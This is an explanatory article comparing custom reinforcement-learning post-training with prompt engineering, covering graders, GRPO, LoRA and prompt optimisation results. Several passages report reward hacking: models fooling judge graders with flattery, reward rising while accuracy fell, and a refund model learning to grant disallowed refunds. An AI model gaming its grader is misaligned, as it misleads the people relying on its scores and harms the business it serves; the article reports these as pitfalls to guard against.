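# Custom reinforcement-learning post-training versus prompt engineering for adapting language models

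## What are the ways to adapt a language model to a job?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies build these models for general use, so an organisation that wants one to do a particular job has to adapt it. It can write instructions for the model, which is called prompt engineering, or it can train the model further. Custom reinforcement-learning (RL) post-training is one kind of further training. The model makes many attempts at the organisation's own tasks, a scoring procedure chosen by the organisation rates each attempt, and training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Vendors usually sell this as "reinforcement fine-tuning".

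### Weights and prompts

A model's output depends on its prompt and its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. IBM says Inkling, a model from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values by having the model predict the next token over a huge body of text and adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. Red Hat (2025) describes the result as a model that can form sentences and predict plausible continuations, which is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training, meaning any training after that stage, teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems or keep to a safety policy. For an organisation doing its own training, the base model is whatever existing model it starts from, although researchers often use the term only for a model that has just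 finished pre-training.

The prompt is all the text a model has been given when it starts its reply. It consists of the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, and usually a system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a product's developer places before every request.

A language model with weights θ assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to every possible reply y to a prompt x. Prompting changes x and training changes θ. Either can make a wanted reply more likely, so either can be used for many of the same jobs. A prompt affects only the request that contains it, so the product has to send it again every time. New weights affect every request sent to the retrained model, including requests that nobody had in mind during training.

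Prompting and retrieval can change a model's behaviour, but they leave its weights, θ, unchanged. Telling a chatbot to answer in French, for example, changes its behaviour. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an article in favour of fine-tuning, therefore overstates the difference when it says that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior".

### Adaptation from outside

OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* includes an example that can illustrate each way of adapting a model. A fictional software company, Copernicus, has to answer questions about its security, such as whether it encrypts stored data. Each answer needs a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation that agrees with the company's written security policy.

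Copernicus could do much of the adaptation without training the model. Its system prompt could state the format and include the whole policy, which is short. The prompt could also include a few past questions with good answers, since models pick up patterns from examples. If the relevant documents ran to thousands of pages, a search program could find the passages that bear on each question and insert only those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The company could also give the model tools, such as a database query that returns the company's current certifications. Engineers call the prompts, tools and control code around a model a harness. Prompt optimisation automatically searches for a prompt that scores well on a task, without changing the model's weights.

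The model has to process all of this on every request, which costs money. The prompt's length is also limited. OpenAI sold ordinary fine-tuning to thousands of organisations before it sold RL, and one reason it gave for buying was that training can use more examples than fit in a single prompt.

### Adaptation from inside

Continued pre-training trains the model further on next-token prediction, using text from the organisation's own field. It requires only a collection of text, which for Copernicus might include its manuals, audit reports and old correspondence. The model gets better at predicting such text, but the training does not distinguish good answers to security questions from bad ones.

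Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, which Copernicus would have to write. In one of OpenAI's examples, the question is whether a company encrypts data in transit, and the right verdict is "needs review" because the policy mentions encryption only for stored data. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training overview* recommends SFT for tasks whose output can be clearly defined and isn't too complex.

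Preference training needs ranked pairs of responses. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes each training example as a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. Training makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable. Copernicus's security officer might struggle to write the ideal explanation but still quickly recognize which of two drafts is more candid about a gap.

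RL needs tasks and a grader, which is the program, model or person that turns an attempt into a reward. OpenAI's grader for Copernicus has two halves. A program checks whether the verdict matches a reference and gives 1 or 0. A second language model rates the explanation between 0 and 1 on a written scale. The reward is then

reward = 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation

so a correct verdict with a half-right explanation earns 0.75. The model answers each question several times, and the software shifts the weights towards the answers that earned more. (GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is one method for this, and scores each attempt, or rollout, against the others on the same task.)

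SFT and RL can use nearly the same materials. Every training question in OpenAI's example comes with a reference verdict and explanation. SFT could train the model to reproduce these, while RL uses them to grade whatever the model writes. In other jobs no reference answer exists, and the grader might instead run the model's code to see whether it works. OpenAI's example includes the security policy in the grading model's instructions but not in the sample questions given to the model being trained, so anything that model learns about the policy during training must come through the scores.

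### Open-weight and closed models

The choice of base model determines which routes are available. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and train the models by any method. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and, as IBM notes, usually require customers to use a hosted service. Prompting works on both kinds, but customers can train a closed model only if its developer sells training for that model, and only by the methods the developer offers.

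The models available for training are often not the newest, which complicates any comparison with prompting. OpenAI supports RL only on the April 2025 version of o4-mini, while it now directs customers of its retiring models to the GPT-6 family. A buyer may well be choosing between a stronger model with a good prompt and an older or smaller model with training. An experiment that prompts and trains the same model is better controlled, but it does not show which of those two options is better.

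A company may also let customers train a model before it lets them download the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) announced a model that customers could already train through the company's service but could not yet download, in either its original or trained form. The company planned to release the weights a week later, once outsiders had finished testing the model's safety.

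### History: from human feedback to checkable answers

Researchers began using RL on language models partly because their existing measures of quality were poor. They trained summarisation models to predict reference summaries and scored them with ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap in wording. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) called both rough proxies for quality. The team asked people to choose between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then used RL to train the summariser against the reward model's score. When people compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, the models trained with feedback did much better than those that had only imitated examples.

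OpenAI's InstructGPT turned this into a general recipe in March 2022. The recipe has three stages: SFT on human demonstrations, training a reward model on human comparisons, and RL against that reward model (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods then simplified the process by learning from preferences without a separate reward model or live RL, so for a while RL seemed optional (Hugging Face, *TRL v1.0*).

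RL came back into use because a program can often check the results of work in mathematics, coding and tool use, and that check can replace a learned model of human preferences. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. Open recipes such as Tülu 3 added it in 2024, and in September of that year OpenAI showed that its o1 model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the amount of computing used in training. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It trained one version, R1-Zero, with RL directly after pre-training, without SFT, and used that version to seed reasoning behaviour in the full model.

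Since then RL has grown from a finishing step into most of the work of training a model. Lambert cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. Lambert worries that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for everyone else. Outside customers can buy a much smaller run that starts from a model somebody else has already post-trained and trains it for one job.

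### RL as a service

OpenAI offered reinforcement-learning (RL) runs to a few customers in an alpha programme in December 2024, and in 2025 it opened RL on o4-mini to verified organisations (*Fine-tuning updates*). Thinking Machines Lab launched its training service, Tinker, as a private beta in October 2025 and announced the end of the waiting list on 12 December (*Tinker*). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added reinforcement fine-tuning to its Bedrock service the same month (*Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains*, 2025). The 66% is an average improvement over base models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a better prompt would have delivered.

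The services on sale in late 2026 differ mainly in how much the customer has to write. At the simpler end, the customer submits a job that runs for hours to days. In Google Cloud's *Quickstart*, a job consists of a file of prompts, the address of a reward function, and settings such as 16 attempts per prompt. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists two base models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. Amazon's other service, SageMaker, offers more models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced the addition of open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters. As of May 2026, Microsoft's Foundry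 service supported OpenAI's o4-mini, with GPT-5 in a private preview. OpenAI itself is leaving this market and has stopped taking new fine-tuning customers.

At the other end, the customer writes the training loop and rents the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes an interface with four functions, which generate text, compute the direction of an update, apply the update and save the state. Tinker started with 14 models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion parameters. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so many customers' runs can share the same hardware. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lets customers choose between such add-ons and full training, and control the rewards, the environments (the tasks, tools and simulated surroundings of a run) and where the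 finished model runs. Together AI lists Qwen, GLM and Kimi among the models it supports. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* advertises a similar choice between add-ons on shared machines, priced per token, and full training on dedicated ones. Baseten has a comparable product in early access.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that few organisations customised models in the past because no platform was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough. That may be right, but the company has a platform to sell, which gives it a reason to favour this explanation. Most organisations may instead have already got what they needed from a prompt.

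### Cost, control and generalisation

An organisation choosing among these routes has to weigh three things, the first of which is cost. Prompting is cheap to start and adds a small cost to every request. Training needs tasks, a grader and computing time before it yields anything, and the trained model may also cost more to run. Google, for example, charges 1.5 times the base price for predictions from a tuned model of the Gemini 3 generation or later. But training can shorten prompts. In Microsoft's example, which used SFT to summarise medical papers, prompts shrank from 800–1,200 tokens to 200–400, by the company's own rather round figures. To combine the two vendors' numbers for illustration, suppose a prompt falls from 1,000 tokens to 300 while the price per token rises by half. The prompt then costs 45% of what it did, but each token of the reply costs 50% more, so a job with long replies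 could easily become more expensive overall.

Control depends on who can read the adaptation, change it or move it elsewhere. Any colleague can read a prompt, undo a bad edit in a minute and move the text to another vendor's model, usually with some rewriting. Nobody can read trained weights in that way, and they are tied to one base model. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the underlying model. An organisation that trains an open-weight model and keeps the file avoids that schedule, but it has to run the model or pay someone else to.

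Generalisation is how well the new behaviour holds on requests unlike those the organisation tested or trained on. Either RL or prompting could generalise better. RL on a few hundred security questions might train Copernicus's model to check what the evidence supports before it answers, which would help with questions nobody anticipated, or it might just teach the model the answers. If Copernicus starts encrypting data in transit, a model with the policy in its prompt has the new fact as soon as someone edits the document, whereas a model that learned the old policy through training may keep answering "needs review" until someone retrains it.

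## How does a custom reinforcement-learning run work, step by step?

Suppose a retailer wants a model to handle refund requests. The model reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then issues the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a person. The retailer has a refund policy, a year of past cases, and a system prompt, but the model still gets many cases wrong with that prompt. Before it can start training the model with RL, the retailer has to prepare tasks, an environment and a grader.

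In the simplest version, the customer supplies a grader and a file of tasks, and OpenAI runs the training loop. OpenAI is closing this service, but its guide still describes the process clearly. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes AI labs that train a separate specialist model for each domain, using SFT and then RL, before merging the specialists into one model. A custom run is much like training one of those specialists, but on a smaller scale.

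### Tasks and environment

A task is a starting situation plus whatever the grader needs to judge the result. For the refund agent, that could be a customer's message, the order record and the correct decision. The retailer can take these from past cases, but it must check the old decisions because some will be wrong. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends looking for tasks where human experts consistently agree and current models struggle. If two experienced clerks would decide a case differently, the reward depends on which of them labelled it, and training pushes the model towards that clerk's habits.

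The retailer also has to divide the cases into one set for training, one for checking progress during the run, and one kept unused until the final test. Cases about the same faulty product belong in the same set, because otherwise the final test would partly measure how well the model remembers its training cases.

The agent also needs an environment to act in. The retailer builds a copy of its order system with invented customers, so that a half-trained model can't pay out real money, and gives the model the tools it will have in the product. If cases take several messages, a second language model can play the customer. Every attempt has to start from a fresh copy, because paying a refund in one attempt would change the records for the next. In OpenAI's service, the company using it lists the available tools for each task, and the grader can score the model's tool calls. A plain question-answering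 job like Copernicus's doesn't need such an environment.

### Graders

The main kinds of grader differ in what they can see and what they cost.

| Grader | What it can see | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the final answer equals a reference answer | Almost nothing per attempt, but every task needs a correct answer |
| Code tests | What the attempt produced or changed, such as whether a program runs or a payment went through | Someone to write the tests, and a safe place to run them for every attempt |
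| A model with a rubric | Anything in the transcript that the rubric asks about, such as tone or reasons | A model call per attempt, and people to check the grades |
| User reactions | Whether real people were satisfied, including for reasons nobody wrote down | Live traffic, long delays and some bad replies to real customers |

Exact match works only if a program can compare the answers reliably. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite competition mathematics questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new question was a + b + c. Refund decisions are easier to compare, but a match on "refund £40" doesn't show who received the money. A test that inspects the order system afterwards can check that the right order was refunded £40 and that nothing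 else changed, but not whether the agent was rude.

A model grader can judge rudeness if its instructions cover it. OpenAI's customers write those instructions, so they still have to write a prompt for the grader, and its details affect which answers are rewarded. OpenAI's rubric for Copernicus has five levels, with sample answers. An explanation that claims encryption in transit without support in the policy scores 0.5. Since the verdict would also be wrong, the whole answer earns 0.25, while an answer stating that the data is not encrypted earns 0. The model therefore gets a small reward for falsely assuring a customer, which a real company might not want.

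*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's record of training runs on one or a few graphics processors. Verma prefers programs to model graders wherever a program can check the result, because a model used as a judge can be fooled, including by flattery. (A later section covers models that exploit their graders.) As in OpenAI's Copernicus example, the retailer could use both, with a program to check the payment and a model to check the wording.

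User reactions are hard to use in this kind of training because the methods below compare several attempts at the same case, while a real customer sees only one reply. A company would probably have to collect reactions first and train a reward model to predict them, as OpenAI did with people's choices between summaries. Customers also tend to be happier when they get their money back, so a model trained on their reactions could learn to give refunds that the company's policy doesn't allow.

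### Checking that the model sometimes succeeds

Before it pays for training, the retailer should run the untrained model several times on each task and grade the results. RL makes successful attempts more likely, so the model must already succeed sometimes. OpenAI warns customers that RL cannot raise a model's success rate on a task if it starts at 0%. Training also can't raise the score of a model that already gets full marks.

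Verma's first serious run lacked this check. The task was far beyond the model, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Verma now sets a rule before each launch that he will stop the run and change the task if the first few steps produce no successes.

A model can score zero even when the task isn't too hard for it. Verma also trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At first, every attempt hit a limit of 256 tokens before reaching an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. In another project, a search agent wrote malformed queries and failed every time until Verma gave it a short round of SFT on a few hundred good examples. A better system prompt might fix a problem like that more cheaply, so the retailer should try one first.

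### Sampling a group and scoring it

Once training starts, the software picks a batch of tasks and has the model attempt each one several times. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. The software records the probability of every token the model chose, to use later when it updates the model.

This stage takes most of the time because the model has to write each attempt token by token. Training systems usually generate the attempts with separate software built for speed, and they have to copy the new weights to it after every update. Verma warns that if this copy fails, the old model keeps producing the attempts while the training software updates a newer one, and the system may not show an error message.

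The aim of the whole process is to raise the expected reward, which *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes in the standard form:

maximise J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the tasks and y from π_θ(· | x)

Here x is a task, y is an attempt, r is the grader's score and θ stands for the weights. J is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at the tasks. The software can't calculate this average exactly, but it can estimate which change to the weights would raise it:

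∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The symbol ∇ means the direction of steepest increase. The formula makes each sampled attempt more probable in proportion to its score. The software uses only this score from the grader, however it was produced, so a program, a person or a customer database can all serve as graders.

Using raw scores makes the updates noisy, however. If every attempt scored either 10 or 11, the rule would reinforce the bad attempts almost as strongly as the good ones. Subtracting a typical score, or baseline, reduces the noise without changing the direction of the update on average. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict the baseline. That network is usually about as large as the model, so by Verma's estimate it roughly doubles the memory a run needs.

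GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the other attempts at the same task instead. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the refund agent attempts one case 8 times and succeeds twice, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

- The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.
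- Each success gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73.
- Each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

The software makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. Because all the attempts faced the same case, the comparison largely accounts for its difficulty. The division also gives rare results more weight, so a single success among the eight attempts would have received +2.65.

In the basic method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including tokens that had no effect on the result. The updates still favor steps that distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Suppose all eight attempts begin by looking up the order, but only the two successful ones then check the delivery date. The lookup receives 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is about zero, so its probability barely changes. The cancellation is exact only if the attempts have equal weight and the lookups are identical.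 The date check receives only positive advantages, so it becomes more common without anyone instructing the model to do it. An irrelevant habit that appeared only in the two successes would get the same credit, and it would take more groups of attempts to tell the two apart.

*DeepSeekMath* also reports that scoring each step of a solution worked better than giving one score at the end. But scoring each step requires a grader that can judge a half-finished solution.

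### When a group teaches nothing

If all eight refund attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software needs a safeguard against dividing by it. The group uses computing time but contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

The chance of getting a mixed group depends on the model's success rate p. For eight independent attempts it is

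1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

About 90% of groups are mixed when the success rate is 25%, but only 34% are at a success rate of 5%, and 8% at 1%. Success rates of 75%, 95% and 99% give the same three figures, so routine refunds that the agent nearly always gets right waste as many groups as cases it nearly always gets wrong. The retailer should choose cases that the agent gets right only some of the time. It should also expect to replace them, because *DAPO* found that the share of tasks the model solved every time kept rising during training.

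Average reward alone can hide this. Verma recommends logging the share of unanimous groups, with separate counts for all-right and all-wrong groups, to show whether the tasks have become too easy or too hard. The log can also help avoid stopping a healthy run. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, 70% of the steps showed zero reward. Verma nearly stopped the run because it looked broken, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

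Partial credit produces more groups with mixed scores. If finding the right order earns 0.2 and making the right decision earns the rest, two attempts that both reach the wrong decision can still get different scores. But the model can then earn points without ever making the right decision.

Changing how attempts are sampled can also help. *DAPO* discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. Adding this to its other improvements raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this discards the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to produce groups of failures, and proposes making more attempts at them instead. For a task with a 1% success rate, increasing the group from 8 attempts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 47%, but requires eight times as much sampling.

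It is uncertain how much all this matters. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reduced the method to one training problem, one attempt per round and no advantage calculation, and their small models still learned. The problem's difficulty made little difference unless the success rate was below 5%, when test accuracy could fall sharply. GRPO's advantage calculation mattered only in those cases, where it reduced the risk of such a fall. Extra attempts per round sped up learning but did not improve the final test score.

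These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and learned mathematics from a single problem, so a refund agent with tools might behave differently. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results from larger groups. On grade-school mathematics, using 16 attempts instead of 4 helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model but did little for the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models. The retailer could reasonably look for cases of medium difficulty before paying for larger groups.

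### The update

The advantages show which attempts to encourage, and the software still has to decide how far to move. A large step based on a few lucky attempts could damage the model. GRPO borrows PPO's solution, which is to compare each token's new probability with the one recorded during sampling:

ρ = π_θ(token) / π_old(token)

For each token, the software then tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

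The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. For a token from one of the successful refund attempts, A = 1.73. As the token becomes more probable, the first term rises until it reaches 2.08 at ρ = 1.2. Above that the term stays flat, so this batch no longer pushes the token's probability up. For a token from a failed attempt, the downward push stops once ρ falls to 0.8. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the min keeps the correcting push in place, even when ρ is outside the limits.

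The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the old and new probabilities are still equal. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of attempts, but *DAPO* made 16, so its model could drift from the version that generated the attempts.

A fixed percentage limit also restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* points out that a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before training stops raising it, while a token at 0.9 has no effective upper limit. This makes it hard for the model to learn an unusual move that worked, such as asking for a photograph of the damage. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower one at 0.8.

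The second term is optional. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets the price of moving. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as

q − log q − 1, where q = π_ref(token) / π_θ(token)

If training hasn't changed a token's probability, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has doubled the probability, q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04 scales that to a penalty of about 0.008, which is small beside an advantage of 1.73 but can add up when many tokens' probabilities change. *DAPO* dropped the penalty because a model that is learning to reason at length has to change a lot from its starting point. The retailer might keep it, since it wants an agent that decides refunds better and otherwise writes much as before.

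The software averages these terms over the tokens and attempts, changes the weights slightly, and starts again with the updated model. The averaging method affects what the model learns. The original GRPO gives each attempt equal weight, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than one in a short attempt. *DAPO* found that this did too little to discourage long, rambling answers, and gave every token equal weight instead.

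### Training a small add-on

The update doesn't have to change all the weights. A model stores most of them in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A (this A has nothing to do with the advantage):

W′ = W + γBA

The constant γ sets the scale, and the rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, B is one column and A is one row, so together they have 8,192 entries. B starts at zero, so the model begins the run behaving exactly like the base model.

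LoRA needs much less memory than training all the weights. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, September 2025), training all the weights usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. LoRA also needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic for each training pass. In RL, the memory savings probably matter more than the arithmetic savings, since most of the time is spent generating attempts.

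This small add-on can hold what the model learns because, according to Schulman, RL gives the model little to store. In SFT, every token of an example answer carries information, roughly one bit by his estimate. In RL, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens, but its score is the only information the model gets about the task, and a pass/fail score carries at most one bit.

In the article's more formal version, the update is the direction that would make the attempt more likely, multiplied by the advantage. Given the current model and the attempt, that direction is the same whatever the grader rewards, so only the advantage can carry information about the reward. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is.

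In one of Schulman's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 add-on for this model has about 3 million trainable numbers, which is more than enough capacity to store that information. A retailer that ran 1,000 cases with 8 attempts each, and repeated this ten times, would collect at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

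The same calculation explains why the choice of tasks matters. An attempt with a 25% chance of success gives 0.81 bits on average, one with a 5% chance gives 0.29, and one that always fails gives none.

The count shows that a small add-on has enough capacity, but not that training will find good values for it. Schulman's experiments tested that too. On two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak performance as training all the weights, within the noise in the results. A larger experiment with a Qwen model gave similar results across several ranks. To match full training, the add-on had to cover all the layers, especially those that hold most of the weights, and it needed a learning rate about ten times higher. Schulman also notes that the one-bit limit may apply only to this family of RL methods. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library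 now repeats the advice that small ranks are usually enough for RL.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full training on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The experiment used PPO and human preferences rather than checkable answers.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took the idea much further with TinyLoRA, an add-on in which many layers share a few trainable numbers. Training 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same number reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. RL's advantage over SFT is expected from Schulman's argument.

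Part of the original 15-point gain may have come from the model learning to answer in the expected format. In the same paper's experiments on harder mathematics, which used a different prompt format and evaluation, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, rather than 76%, and training 13 numbers raises its score to 91.8%. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed larger add-ons.

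Results on the harder problems depended on the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from full training, averaged over six tests. For a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, training 196 gave only 29%, and training 100,000 gave 80%. So the retailer can't assume that the smallest add-on will be enough for its own job.

A larger add-on isn't always safer. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov (2026) found that LoRA was stable under GRPO at low ranks but failed abruptly as the rank rose. Two other kinds of add-on stayed stable over a wider range of settings and performed competitively with full training while changing less than 0.6% of the parameters. Since LoRA failed as the add-on grew, the cause must be how the training behaves, not too little capacity. Schulman saw no such collapse, but he tuned the learning rate separately for each rank,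 which may account for some of the difference. A low rank on all layers seems sensible for a first run.

### Testing and choosing a checkpoint

During the run, the software saves copies of the model called checkpoints. The last one is not necessarily the best.

OpenAI's service reports the average training reward and the average validation reward. The training reward fluctuates because each step uses different tasks. The validation reward is easier to compare between steps because it always comes from the same held-back tasks. The service saves a checkpoint whenever it measures the validation reward and keeps the three with the highest scores. Customers can also pause a job, test the current model and then resume. The service counts grading errors separately, which is useful because a broken grader can make the model look bad.

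A high validation reward means only that the grader scored the answers highly. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Ghosh and colleagues saw a milder mismatch when they compared models on grade-school mathematics, where the model with the highest reward was not the most accurate. OpenAI tells customers to look at the model's answers before they deploy it, in case it has memorised the training data or learned to exploit the grader. The retailer should have someone who knows the refund policy read a sample of complete transcripts, including some with perfect scores.

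The final test then uses the cases set aside at the start. Picking the best of many checkpoints favours those that scored well on the validation tasks by chance, so the winning score is probably a little too high. The final set should also be large enough to show a real difference. If an agent gets half the cases right, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 cases and about 2 with 500. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

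The retailer should compare the chosen checkpoint with the untrained model on those same cases. For a fair comparison, the untrained model should have the best prompt the retailer can write, along with the same tools and the same limit on answer length as the checkpoint.

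## Does reinforcement learning beat an optimised prompt on the same task?

A trained model usually beats the same model with a first-draft prompt, but that doesn't show that training was necessary. Some of what a model learns in training could go into the prompt instead, such as the answer format, a rule that the first draft left out, or the right order of steps. The comparison is also uneven, because a training run uses hundreds of graded examples and thousands of attempts, while someone may have spent only an afternoon on the prompt. A fair test would use a program to search for a better prompt, with the same examples, the same grader and a reasonable number of attempts.

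*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimised prompts beat RL on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The test system searches once, summarises what it found and then writes a second search query. The first-draft prompt for that query was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The system scored 42.3% with its first-draft prompts, 43.3% after RL and 62.3% after prompt optimisation with GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto). Comparing RL only with the first-draft prompts would have missed a 20-point improvement that needed no training.

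### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Like an RL run, GEPA needs a starting prompt, some training tasks and a grader. It sets aside part of the tasks for comparing prompts and learns from the rest. It then repeats four steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and runs the system on three tasks.
2. It collects the full transcripts, including the reasoning and tool calls, along with the scores and any explanation the grader can give, such as an error message or a list of broken rules.
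3. A language model reads all this, diagnoses the failures and writes a new version of the prompt. If the system uses several prompts, GEPA rewrites one at a time.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the version. Otherwise it adds the version to the pool and scores it on all the tasks it set aside.

When GEPA has used up its budget of attempts, it returns the prompt with the best average on the tasks it set aside.

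Suppose the retailer's refund agent refuses a valid claim because it counted the return period from the order date. The reflecting model can identify that mistake in the transcript and add a line to the prompt telling the agent to count from delivery. For HotpotQA, GEPA turned the one-line prompt into about a page of advice. The new prompt explains that the first search often covers only part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

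To pick a prompt in step 1, GEPA first finds the best score on each set-aside task and keeps every prompt that achieved one. It then drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto frontier. GEPA picks among them at random, favouring those that are best on more tasks. If it always picked the prompt with the best average, it could use its whole budget on small changes to a single idea.

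For example, suppose prompt A gets refund cases 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets only case 4 right, and prompt C gets cases 1 and 2 right. GEPA drops C because A solves both of C's cases and one more. It then picks A three times out of four and B once. B has the worst average of the three, but a later rewrite may build on the part of it that solves case 4.

On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3 with this rule, but to only 54.9 when it always rewrote its best prompt.

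### GEPA against GRPO

The main comparison used Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on six tasks. GRPO had 24,000 attempts on each.

| Task | What the system has to do | First draft | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | Find all the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
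| PUPA | Get help from an untrusted model without leaking personal details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | Obey precise rules about the form of an answer | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks, and GRPO scored higher on the sixth, AIME. GEPA averaged about 55 and GRPO about 49, up from 45 before either was applied. The version published at the ICLR conference, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026), *GEPA*, gives the lead as 6 percentage points. The first preprint, from July 2025, gave it as 10% but covered only four tasks. The two mathematics benchmarks account for the change, since GEPA's lead on the other four tasks still averages 10 points.

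Some of these differences are too small to mean much. GEPA leads by 2.7 points on IFBench, but that test has 294 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. GRPO's 6-point lead on AIME amounts to nine more correct answers out of 150, since the system answered each of the test's 30 questions five times. The leads on HotpotQA and HoVer, with 300 test questions each, are much too large to be due to chance.

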